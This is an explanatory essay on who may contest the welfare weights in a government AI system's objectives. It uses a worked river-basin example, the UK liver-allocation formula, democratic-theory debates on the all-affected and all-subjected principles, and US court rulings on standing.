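# Who may challenge an AI administrator's objectives: non-citizens, future generations and nonhumans

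## What does it mean to contest an AI administrator's objectives?

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out public policy by pursuing goals that someone has set for it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments use algorithmic systems to help determine who is eligible for public services. It also describes newer "agentic" systems, which plan, adapt to circumstances and pursue goals over long sequences of actions. No AI administrator runs a state today, although Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Most of the evidence on who may challenge one therefore comes from courts, public offices and the narrower systems that governments already operate.

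An AI administrator's objective is the goal it pursues, including whose interests count and by how much. How much a party's interests count can be set by a welfare weight, the number by which the objective multiplies that party's gains and losses. A weight of one counts them in full, and a weight of zero ignores them. Standing is the recognised right to bring a challenge and get a decision on it. Citizens are the obvious candidates for standing, but it is harder to decide whether foreigners, people not yet born, animals, rivers or AI systems should have it too. One broad answer is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

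### A river basin in two countries

Suppose two countries share a river, and the upstream country lets an AI administrator allocate the water. Its legislature instructs the system to maximise the sum of everyone's gains, with each person's gain multiplied by that person's welfare weight. The upstream country has 1 million citizens, and 500,000 foreigners live downstream. Policy A gives each citizen 10 units of benefit but leaves each foreigner 6 units worse off. Policy B leaves more water in the river, gives each citizen 8 units and does not harm the foreigners.

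| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million | 1,000,000 × 8 = 8 million |
| Foreigners, before weighting | 500,000 × −6 = −3 million | 0 |
| Total with foreigners at weight zero | 10 million | 8 million |
| Total with foreigners at weight one | 7 million | 8 million |

If the foreigners' weight is zero, Policy A scores 10 million and Policy B scores 8 million. If it is one, Policy A's score falls to 7 million and Policy B's stays at 8 million. In general, Policy A scores 10 − 3*w* million at weight *w*, so the policies tie when *w* is two-thirds, and Policy A scores higher when *w* is below that. The foreigners' weight can be low even if nobody dislikes them, because the legislature may never have thought about them.

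Suppose a downstream farmer appeals with good records, which prove that the engineers underestimated the damage and that each foreigner really loses 9 units. At a weight of zero, no evidence about the size of the foreigners' losses can change the policy, because those losses are multiplied by zero. At a weight of one half, her evidence would have changed it, since A's score would have dropped from 8.5 million to 7.75 million, below B's 8 million.

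### Disputing a decision and disputing a goal

A complaint against an AI administrator may be that it applied its goal wrongly in a particular case, perhaps because it used the wrong acreage or confused two villages, or it may be that the goal itself is wrong. A farmer who appeals with evidence of a mistake will lose her appeal if the system did exactly what its legislature specified.

Much of the law and research on challenging algorithms deals with mistakes in individual cases. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects a person's right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision" (quoted in Huang and Grote, 2026). Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, defines contestability as giving someone enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. It separates this from justification, which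 concerns whether anyone should be using the model at all. A person who contests a decision has to find the error in it, but the burden of justifying the model falls on developers and authorities, who have to show that it is reliable.

Huang and Grote expect experts to check reliability and the public to receive the assurance. That seems right for accuracy, which most people cannot test. This arrangement works much less well for a welfare weight, because no test data could show that the correct weight for a foreigner is zero. Huang and Grote add a moral requirement that public bodies justify their rules by principles that citizens could not reasonably reject. That wording leaves open whether a foreigner's rejection matters.

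The most exact account of contesting a decision comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Take a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay. It cannot observe whether an applicant would repay, so it estimates a probability from her income, debts and so on, and lends if the probability passes a threshold. The refusal of a loan can then go wrong in two ways. The applicant would in fact have repaid, or the bank's data or model gave her a worse probability than her true circumstances warrant. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three types of evidence that should make the bank reverse itself:

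- false information about the applicant, where the correction would change the result
- further facts about her that the model neglected and that would overturn the decision
- conflicting predictions from other models with equally good support

All of this holds the bank to its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly set aside challenges to the principles themselves, such as a student's argument that schools should not punish AI use in exams at all. They define a decision as correct if it matches what the decision-maker set out to do, so Policy A is correct at weight zero.

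*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes explanations, which are factual accounts of how a system reached its output, from justifications, which are accounts of why the output was acceptable. In the basin, the explanation is that the system multiplied the foreigners' losses by zero. The farmer needs something closer to a justification, because she wants to know why the number was zero.

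*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. They challenged the system's outputs, its design, the setting in which an institution used it, the institution's own practices, or infrastructure such as data centres. Disputes often began with one concrete harm and widened to the choices behind it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, the algorithm treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors, so a parent disputing a single finding also had reason to dispute the use of nationality.

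The 43 cases are mostly ones that attracted publicity, so they cannot show how often a challenge to a goal succeeds. They do suggest that challenges struggle when the harms lie mostly in the future and the demands go against the institution's core interests. Pi and colleagues found that visible coalitions got little in three such cases, which concerned facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. An objection to a welfare weight may well have both features.

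### A British case: who gets the liver

People have made both complaints about an existing system, though it is far narrower than an AI administrator. In 2018 the United Kingdom began to allocate most donated livers nationally, using a formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states the aim of placing each organ with the patient most likely to benefit, which should increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used registry data to model survival on the list and survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would receive livers under each model and under a Transplant Benefit Score that combines them. The score is a patient's predicted survival with the liver minus their predicted survival without it, and the patient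 with the highest score gets the first offer.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the formula counts survival only up to five years, apparently because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Within those five years, most groups of patients have about the same expected survival after a transplant, roughly 4.5 years. In a made-up example, an older patient would live one year without a transplant and a younger patient two and a half. Subtracting these from 4.5 gives the older patient a score of 3.5 and the younger one 2, even if the transplant would give the younger patient another forty years.

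A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015, before the scheme started. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found that doctors could not override the score and that she could not appeal it. A national panel heard appeals about who could join the waiting list, but winning one did not raise a patient's score. An appeal about errors in the data would not have helped a young patient whose data were correct.

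The scheme also contained a more ordinary error. Its model predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients who did not have cancer, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. A 2022 revision addressed this error but did not change the five-year cap.

The cap was arguably a mistake as well, since the declared aim was years of life and the code measured something else. A challenger can use that mismatch to attack the code without attacking the aim. But the patients went on to dispute the aim too. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for more weight on years gained beyond the cap, and for the scheme to take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient described being unable to do anything except nap on the sofa, which survival figures do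 not measure.

The official review recommended an appeals process, refined objectives for the scheme, and an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support, the charity for people with the liver disease PSC, endorsed all three in its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*. That December, ten years after the first warning, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. The complaint was about the algorithm's goal, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that the algorithm saves more lives than the system before it. The challengers were patients inside the health service, with charities supporting them and a consultation to respond to, both of which the foreigners downstream lack.

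### Could someone calculate the right objective?

Experts cannot settle how to weigh an AI administrator's objectives. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that no established science determines which goal a system governing society should optimise, and they report doubts about optimising a society for any single measure. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI to pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, still requires a list of people to start from.

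*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more hopeful about the technology, arguing that AI systems truly aligned to the public good would need less oversight. It also holds that trade-offs between values require a democratic legitimacy that no technical system can supply, although such a system could show who would gain and lose. The basin example suggests why this need for legitimacy limits the case for less oversight, since an AI administrator could match the upstream legislature's idea of the public good perfectly and still ignore half a million people.

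In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system optimises the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives anyone the right to set them and whether the people living under the system accept that authority.

An objector may also have trouble finding out what the objective is. A language model may have no written list of weights like the invented legislature's. In the simulation behind *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), language models distribute work among a community of recipients over many rounds, and the experimenters score the results for efficiency and equality. Limiting the length of the models' output changed the allocations, as did attempts at persuasion. Anyone challenging such an administrator would first have to infer its weights from its behaviour, and those weights might change.

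### Being counted, objecting and voting

A party's interests count if its welfare weight is above zero. It has a right to object if it has standing, meaning that a court, tribunal or agency must hear its challenge and rule on it. It has a vote if it shares in choosing the objective or the policy. People tend to conflate these three things in political arguments, but they can lead to different water policies.

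Policy B wins if the foreigners' interests count at weight one. But if the foreigners get a vote instead, and all 1.5 million people vote for whichever policy suits them better, Policy A wins, because the citizens outvote the foreigners two to one and a ballot doesn't record how much each person stands to lose.

Being counted does not guarantee a good result either. If each foreigner had stood to lose 3 units, Policy A would have won by 8.5 million to 8 million with everyone counted at full weight. If the engineers have the figure wrong, a foreigner who is counted but cannot object has no way to make them correct it.

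People can have a right to object without having a vote. Abiri proposes letting people petition to change a system's rules, requiring the authority to respond, and providing remedies that can change the rules as well as individual outcomes. If foreigners could petition, the upstream government would have to answer the farmer about the zero weight, but she would have no share in the decision. How much she gained would depend on the tribunal's powers. If it could only demand reasons, the legislature would be free to keep the zero, whereas a tribunal that could strike down the weight would have something close to a veto.

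The usual democratic worry about such a veto is that judges should not overrule elected legislatures. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses an exception for cases where the political process appears to have failed to recognise the rights or interests of minorities. The downstream foreigners need another route more than an outvoted minority does, because they had no vote at all. But a court that protects minorities among its own citizens may not think it owes outsiders the same protection.

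### Foreigners, later residents and fish

Suppose Policy A also drains groundwater that people living in the basin a century from now will need, and lowers the summer flow so far that many of the river's fish die. The sums above leave out these future residents and the fish, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight.

The foreigners can keep records, hire lawyers and say for themselves what the water is worth to them. The upstream country's law stops them from bringing a challenge, and changing that law would be enough to allow it.

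No change in the law could bring the later residents to court today, so they need a proxy, a person or office that brings claims for those who cannot. The proxy has to guess how many people will live in the basin, and whether they will farm it or get their water some other way. Those people may one day be able to say the proxy got it wrong, but the groundwater will be gone by then.

The fish already exist, and a biologist can count those that die, so harm to them is in some ways easier to prove than harm to later residents. But the fish will never be able to argue a case or instruct their proxy, though the proxy can watch how they behave. People also disagree on a more basic question, whether a fish is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, whether or not it can act or speak.

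That dispute is separate from the question of who can hold legal rights. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Companies qualify, though no one supposes they feel pain, and a legislature could make the river a legal person on the same terms. The difficulty with AI systems is nearly the opposite of the difficulty with the fish, because AI systems can already produce a competent legal argument but it is unclear whether they have any interests to protect.

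## Does being affected by a decision give someone a right to a say?

The foreigners downstream would lose water because of a decision they had no part in, and many people would say that this alone entitles them to a hearing. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the modern form of this idea to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". According to *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024), the maxim belonged to private law and entered democratic theory only in the last several decades.

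Many scholars credit the modern version of this idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he quickly began to worry about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in US elections because US politics affects them so much, and Dahl could not entirely dismiss the suggestion.

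### The boundary problem

The principle attracts philosophers because it might solve the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides. Arrhenius (2018) points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that every notion of democracy refers to some "people" who decide together. The group cannot settle its membership by voting, because it would already need members to hold the vote. Suppose the upstream country holds a ballot on whether the foreigners may vote on water policy. Someone has to decide who votes in that ballot, and holding another ballot to decide this would raise the same question again.

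One response is to take the existing community as given and say that democracy only concerns how its members treat one another. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks this has absurd results. On this view, a country where one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one where every adult could. People who campaigned for votes for women or the working class would have been wrong to do so in the name of democracy.

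The all-affected principle seems to avoid the regress because it gives a say to those a decision affects, and who they are is a matter of fact.

### How Goodin arrives at a worldwide electorate

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin argues that we can't know who will be affected by a decision when we need to settle who may vote on it. The natural reading of the principle that affected people should have a say is that the people a decision actually affects should get a vote. But whom it affects depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes.

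If foreigners should have votes only when a decision harms them, and always when it does, every choice of electorate may be wrong. Suppose we change one number in the river basin example, so that 1.5 million foreigners live downstream and 1 million citizens live upstream, and everyone votes for the policy that suits them better. If only the citizens vote, Policy A wins and the foreigners lose water, so they should have had votes. If the foreigners vote too, they outnumber the citizens and Policy B wins. Policy B leaves the foreigners no worse off, so under the same rule they should not have had votes.

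An obvious repair is to count everyone whom any of the available options would affect. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) imagines a choice between an option that would change only one person's situation and another that would change only a second person's. Both people have something at stake because one of them will miss out whichever option wins. On this reading, the foreigners qualify because Policy A might have won.

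But the upstream legislature might also have considered a Policy C, which would divert water from a different river and harm a third country. If only the options on the agenda count, whoever sets the agenda also decides who gets a vote. Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This includes almost everyone, because a government could have spent almost any of its money or time on somebody else. In a passage Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin accepts that ideally almost every person on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

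Goodin does not mind that this lets in people with nothing at stake. He argues that if people vote purely on their interests, those without a stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people but not to another million who can also vote. On Goodin's argument, about 500,000 of the million would vote each way, leaving the thousand to decide. Lagerspetz replies that in real life people vote on trivial interests, old prejudices and opinions about how their neighbours should live, so the thousand would depend on the goodwill of the million.

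Random votes do not cancel exactly, either. A million coin flips typically leave a gap of about 1,000 between heads and tails, so even if all of the thousand agreed, they would be outvoted about one time in six.

Goodin concedes that a worldwide electorate may be impossible. States will not readily give up their own electorates, people speak different languages, and their sympathy for distant strangers is limited enough that a global democracy might even be undesirable for now. He wrote in 2007 that if the ideal is wildly impractical, we should look for the feasible arrangement that best approximates it. His later chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) suggests that distant people could vote on the particular sorts of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide matters between levels of government. The downstream foreigners would then vote on the river but not on upstream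 schools. He considers guardians for people not yet born, who cannot vote.

Lagerspetz objects that "best approximates" needs some measure of closeness. If the whole world cannot vote on the river, the whole basin may not be the next best electorate, since whatever ruled out the larger vote may also count against the smaller one. Any feasible electorate needs a boundary, and Goodin's ideal has none to copy. Lagerspetz concludes that the principle cannot serve the purpose people wanted it for.

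That seems right for drawing up electoral rolls. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, even if the remedy is not a vote. The foreigners downstream would meet this test without anyone having to identify everyone else in the world who does.

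### A vote for those who must obey

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, the view that everyone bound by a law or authority should have a say in it. Its supporters can appeal to Rousseau and Kant's idea that free people give laws to themselves. Olympe de Gouges appealed to the principle during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle also seems more realistic, because the people who must obey a country's laws are roughly the people who can vote there now.

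In the basin, the all-subjected principle would probably exclude the foreigners downstream. The upstream law limits how much water upstream farmers may take, but it doesn't require anyone downstream to do anything, even if their wells run dry.

In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible account of what it means to be subject to a law. They conclude that even the best account has serious difficulties, and that treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle might best resolve them. In an earlier version, published in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, a collection edited by Bowman (2022), they work through a series of examples.

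Suppose Sweden proposes to ban its residents from running online betting sites. An Australian seems to have no claim to vote on this. But if Sweden instead made it a crime under Swedish law to run such a site anywhere in the world, the law would purport to bind everyone, so everyone should have a vote. Some real laws have this reach. The US law against giving material support to terrorists explicitly covers foreigners outside the United States, and states have long claimed the right to prosecute pirates of any nationality.

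It is also unclear whom an ordinary law binds. A Bavarian rule about making sausages might bind only sausage-makers. Then the people who eat the sausages get no vote on it, and by the same reasoning only polluters may vote on pollution, not the people who drink the water. Alternatively, the rule might bind all Bavarians conditionally: if you make sausages, make them this way. Sausage-eaters then get a vote, but only because they might start making sausages. And if "if you make sausages" can be such a condition, so can "if you live in Bavaria", which would give the rest of the world a vote too. Supporters of the principle could roughly reproduce present electorates by counting Bavarians who don't make sausages as bound by the rule, but not people who live outside Bavaria. But Goodin and Arrhenius point out that this assumes the fit with existing practice that the principle was supposed to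 deliver.

Some supporters would give the vote only to people who are subject to a significant proportion of a country's laws. Counting laws doesn't help much, because a legislature can put the same duties into one statute or ten. The sensible test is how much the laws matter to a person's life, which means how much they affect her. Governments can also do great harm without ordering anyone to do anything, for instance by going to war or withdrawing from a treaty. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore regard being bound by a law as one way of being affected by it, though perhaps a morally special one.

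Much of this argument depends on supporters of the all-subjected principle claiming that it matches present practice. They could drop that claim and accept a larger electorate. In the same collection, Vuko Andrić defends the principle by appealing to the conceptual link between democracy and self-government. His defense does not require existing electorates to be right.

The pollution example is harder to answer, and it matters for AI administrators because they may govern largely by allocating resources. When the system in the basin closes a sluice, it gives nobody downstream an order. If only subjection to orders counted, an administrator that cut off people's water would owe them less of a say than one that fined them for using too much.

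### Which effects should count?

Critics of the all-affected principle complain that "affected" is too vague. Lagerspetz gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who is distressed by the thought that his neighbours may be having homosexual relationships. If his distress counts, almost anyone can claim a say in anything, but if it doesn't, someone must decide which harms are real and may end up overruling people about their own interests. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, argues that those who use this principle to defend global democracy do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected.

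Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will matter a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, extends the point to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They had important interests at stake, but Stilz does not think this entitled them to vote on admissions policy. They would have outnumbered the university's students and faculty, and would probably have voted to admit themselves.

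Warren replies that only essential interests should count, by which he means interests in developing one's abilities and in governing one's own life, alone and with others. Letting the suitors vote would override the woman's control of her own life, which is one of the things the all-affected principle is meant to protect. Stilz answers that the suitors also have an interest in their own development, since each wants to marry the person he loves. She thinks Warren's answer depends on a separate theory of people's rights, and that the all-affected principle adds little.

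Stilz has the stronger argument, but the dispute matters less in the case of the basin. Almost anyone would count water for crops as an essential interest, and a country's claim to drain a shared river is much weaker than a woman's right to refuse a husband. Vagueness about which interests are essential is more of a problem in intermediate cases, such as a downstream hotel whose guests liked the view of the river when it was full.

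Another complaint is that the electorate would change from one decision to the next. Dahl noticed that residents of one city might have similar interests in its schools but very different interests in its zoning, so the principle might give some of them a vote on one and not the other. An AI administrator might adjust a river's flow every hour, and nobody could draw up a new electoral roll each time. Goodin's worldwide electorate would solve this because it would never change, but it brings back Lagerspetz's problem.

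Warren prefers overlapping bodies that each deal with one issue, such as trade, migration or climate change, and he points to UN agencies and treaty organisations as early examples. Governments already overlap a good deal. Dahl counted 1,467 separate political entities in the New York metropolitan region. Giving people a say over an AI administrator's objective instead of each decision would also help, since the objective would presumably change much less often than decisions such as where to set the sluices.

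### Weighting votes by stakes

Dahl also worried that if being affected gives someone a say, being more affected should presumably give them a bigger say, and people who pay more tax might demand more votes. This seems inconsistent with political equality.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that each person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects that person's interests. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which is immensely important to a different person, who wants it, and slightly annoying to the other two. With one vote each, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses what they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, and each person's large stake is bigger than the other two people's small stakes combined, all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby think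 weighting votes this way gives people more control over their own lives.

In the original basin, with 500,000 foreigners, a person's stake is the difference between their outcomes under the two policies. A citizen gets 10 units under Policy A and 8 under Policy B, so her stake is 2. A foreigner loses 6 units under Policy A and nothing under Policy B, so her stake is 6.

| | For Policy A | For Policy B |
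|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Votes weighted by stakes | 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 million | 500,000 × 6 = 3 million |

Policy B now wins by 1 million, which is also its lead in total benefit when the foreigners have a welfare weight of one. If everyone votes for their own interests and votes are proportional to gains and losses, the policy with the larger total benefit always wins. Similarly, Arrhenius reports in Bowman's collection that if representatives vote on behalf of future people, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare.

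Weighted votes therefore do little to protect a small group when the majority's total gains exceed the group's total losses. If each foreigner stood to lose only 3 units, Policy A would win by 2 million to 1.5 million.

Angell and Huseby's method also requires someone to measure each person's stakes: how many of her interests a decision affects, how much she cares about each of them, and how far the decision affects them. If the AI administrator's engineers make these estimates, they also determine how much each vote counts. The farmer whose records show a loss of 9 units would vote with a weight of 6, two-thirds of what she was owed. She could not correct the estimate by voting, so she would need a right to object to it.

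Other proposals try to keep more equality. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the places and issues where they have something at stake. In the basin, Policy B would win if the foreigners spent more than twice as large a share of their votes on the river as the citizens did. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust votes according to how well off people are. They argue that one person, one vote expresses equal respect when stakes are roughly equal, but that when stakes are very unequal it lets people who are barely affected outvote people with a lot to lose.

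Angell and Huseby reject both schemes, but they have to explain why their own would not give the rich more power. The owner of a huge estate beside the river, for example, has a lot of money at stake in the water. They answer that having more money at stake does not have to mean having a stronger interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Their answer also works only if whoever measures the stakes is willing to discount the estate owner's money, which the owner would probably oppose.

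Stilz argues that equal votes reinforce citizens' equal social status, which is a reason to keep their votes equal even when their stakes differ. This reason is harder to apply to the foreigners because they are not members of upstream society, and she leaves open whether equal status requires democratic institutions beyond the state.

### Why a continuing people might matter

Stilz mainly objects that a vote in an enormous electorate gives no one much control. If a large group of friends votes on what you will have for dinner, you are less free than if you order for yourself. In a global democracy, each person would share power with about 7 billion others, and anyone could end up in a permanent minority.

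She thinks people govern themselves when they belong to a group whose values and procedures they broadly accept, even if they often lose. In her own academic department, for example, she would rather have her colleagues outvote her on an appointment than have the dean overrule them and hire the candidate she preferred. This kind of acceptance develops as people cooperate through institutions they come to value, so the group's continuity matters and outsiders cannot simply be added to it.

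Stilz then imagines that after 1945 the United States had annexed the part of Germany it occupied, following a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes and almost all the votes in favour came from Americans. The people affected have voted, yet the annexation still looks illegitimate. A supporter of weighted votes could reply that the Germans should have won because they had far more at stake. That reply works less well for her other example, in which the Navajo Nation decides whether its elementary schools should teach in Navajo or only in English. Textbook salesmen and English teachers have real interests in the answer, but Stilz thinks they should not have even a small vote.

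Warren responds that individuals are what matter morally in a democracy, and that states should not exercise their autonomy at the expense of people outside them. Stilz agrees that justice limits a people's right to govern itself, and that decision-makers must take account of the outsiders they affect and not impose significant harms on them. She distinguishes having one's interests taken into account, which she says almost every moral view endorses, from having institutional influence over the decision. Her argument against giving the foreigners a vote therefore does not justify giving their losses zero weight.

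### Objecting without a vote

Stilz's example of cross-border harm closely resembles the basin. Factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia, and someone proposes a joint vote. Peruvians outnumber Bolivians by about 30 million to 10 million, and nearly all the Peruvians want to protect the factory jobs, so the Bolivians lose. Stilz suggests that an international commission might produce a fairer result if it heard representatives of the people affected and let them contest or appeal its rulings, even though they would have no direct influence over the decision.

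Supporters of the all-affected principle also consider forms of influence other than voting. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and having a union negotiate on one's behalf. They also include a weaker, passive form, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. Warren adds legal standing and representation by advocacy groups. Carol Gould, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, says outsiders affected by a decision need democratic input into it, though not necessarily fully equal rights to participate.

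A right to object is easier to justify for the foreigners than a vote, partly because it leaves the upstream electorate and its institutions unchanged, so Stilz's worry about swamping a people with outsiders does not arise. The strength of an objection also does not depend on how many people make it. One farmer with good records could establish that the losses are 9 units each, whereas half a million foreign votes would still lose to a million upstream votes.

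Vagueness about who is affected also does less damage when deciding who may complain than when deciding who may vote. Officials have to decide before an election who is affected enough to vote, and including too many people can change the result. A tribunal can hear the hotel owner's complaint about the view and then dismiss it, though admitting too many complainants wastes its time.

Stilz herself notes, however, that a benevolent monarch might let his subjects plead their case and still give them no power over his decision. The boundary problem can also return when someone has to appoint the tribunal and choose the standard it applies. If the upstream legislature does both, it could tell the tribunal to check only whether the AI administrator followed its objective, and the farmer would lose for the same reason as before.

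The more power the tribunal has, the more justification it needs. A duty to hear the foreigners and give reasons takes very little control from the upstream citizens. A power to rewrite the objective might take more from them than foreign votes would, since half a million foreigners could not outvote them. As a middle option, the tribunal could reject a weight of zero for the foreigners and leave the legislature to choose another. Stilz's view allows for this, because she thinks international courts and regulators may be better than global democracy at making decision-makers take account of outsiders.

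### The boundary problem in AI

People who want to "democratise AI" also face the boundary problem. Some want the public to help research and design AI systems, some want outsiders on the boards that oversee AI companies' work, and others want democratic states to have more control over the companies. If everyone affected by a company's AI had to have an equal say in it, the company would have to consult much of the world.

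The all-subjected principle gives a narrower answer. Someone who chooses to use a company's app is affected by its design but not subject to it. If the government required everyone to report their health through an app during a pandemic, and prosecuted those who refused, everyone would be subject to the app and have a stronger claim to a say.

One argument is that a company's employees should have more say over its AI than outsiders, because employees have to follow the company's orders and are more likely to share a culture and a common purpose, whereas most outsiders are merely affected. Outsiders could still test products or give advice. On this view, adding more outsiders would not achieve much if managers can ignore the employees who already raise ethical concerns. It would be better to give employees more power at work and have elected governments put pressure on the companies.

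This is plausible for a company that sells a product people can refuse, but it does not apply well to an AI administrator. The engineers who maintain the system could resign, while the people who depend on the river have no other water. The collection edited by Bowman includes a paper on whether AI systems themselves could belong to the electorate, although it is uncertain whether they will ever meet the conditions.

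Control by elected governments addresses a different complaint, that companies have too much power and too little accountability. It still gives no say to the foreigners downstream, because they are not among the voters to whom an elected government answers.

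## Who can take a government's AI system to court or a regulator today?

The downstream farmer's right to object is worth little unless a court or regulator has to hear her. Courts have no separate rules on standing for challenges to AI systems, so she would have to meet the same conditions as anyone else who challenges a government. Those conditions vary widely by country.

### The American test

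The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court set out what a claimant must show:

- injury in fact, a harm to the claimant that is concrete and particular, and that has happened or is about to happen
- causation, meaning that the harm is fairly traceable to the conduct she complains of
- redressability, meaning that a ruling in her favour would probably put the harm right

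That case was also about dams and people far away from them. US law requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects that could threaten endangered species, and in 1986 the government decided this duty did not cover projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued. One of its members had visited Egypt, where American officials were helping oversee repairs to the Aswan High Dam, and hoped to go back and see the Nile crocodile. Another had visited Sri Lanka, where American aid paid for part of a huge dam and irrigation scheme, and hoped to return to see elephants and leopards. When lawyers asked her when she would go, she said she didn't know because there was a civil war.

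The Court ruled that plans to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury. Four of the nine justices added that winning the case might not help the animals, since American aid covered less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan scheme and the work could go on without it. Congress had let "any person" sue to enforce the Endangered Species Act, but the Court held that Congress cannot give everybody a right to sue just to make the government follow the law.

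### Harms that many people share

US federal courts dismiss "generalised grievances", which are complaints any citizen could make, such as that the government is breaking the law. They can still hear a case about a harm that many people share. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the election regulator to make a lobbying group disclose its finances. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but the Supreme Court let the case go ahead because lacking it was a concrete harm to each voter.

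The Court was even more generous to a state in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, arguing that rising seas were submerging its coast. The Court gave the state "special solicitude" by a 5–4 majority, partly because states gave up some of their powers when they joined the union and partly because Congress had given them a right to challenge this kind of refusal. New American cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but the majority thought it was enough that regulation would slow the damage.

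A foreign government downstream could not easily use this argument, since it has given up no powers to the country upstream. The argument has also become less useful to American states. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana argued that federal guidelines on whom to arrest for immigration offences raised their spending on prisons and public services. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, and Justice Gorsuch suggested in a separate opinion that lower courts should stop relying on special solicitude.

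The Court has applied the test strictly to private claimants too. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it unanimously held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion drug lacked standing to challenge the rules on it. Their organisations had spent money opposing the rules, but the Court said that such spending does not give a group standing. It also accepted that there might be nobody who could sue.

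In January 2026 the Court was more lenient in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, in which a congressman challenged his state's rule on counting postal votes that arrive after election day. The majority held that a candidate has a personal interest in the rules for counting votes in his election, even if he can't show that he lost votes or money because of them. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that every voter has the same interest in a lawful count. The three-part test still stands, but the majority treated an unlawful process as an injury to someone competing in it.

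### Putting a welfare weight through the test

Suppose for now that the farmer could use the American test even though she is a foreigner. She complains that the AI administrator's objective gives people like her too little weight.

The farmer must first show an injury, and a low welfare weight may not be one. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court held that only those people could sue for damages over the reports. The other 6,332 had a false label in the company's files, but it had not yet done them any concrete harm. A low welfare weight that has not yet changed a decision looks rather similar, so the farmer would have a stronger case if she complained about her dry well.

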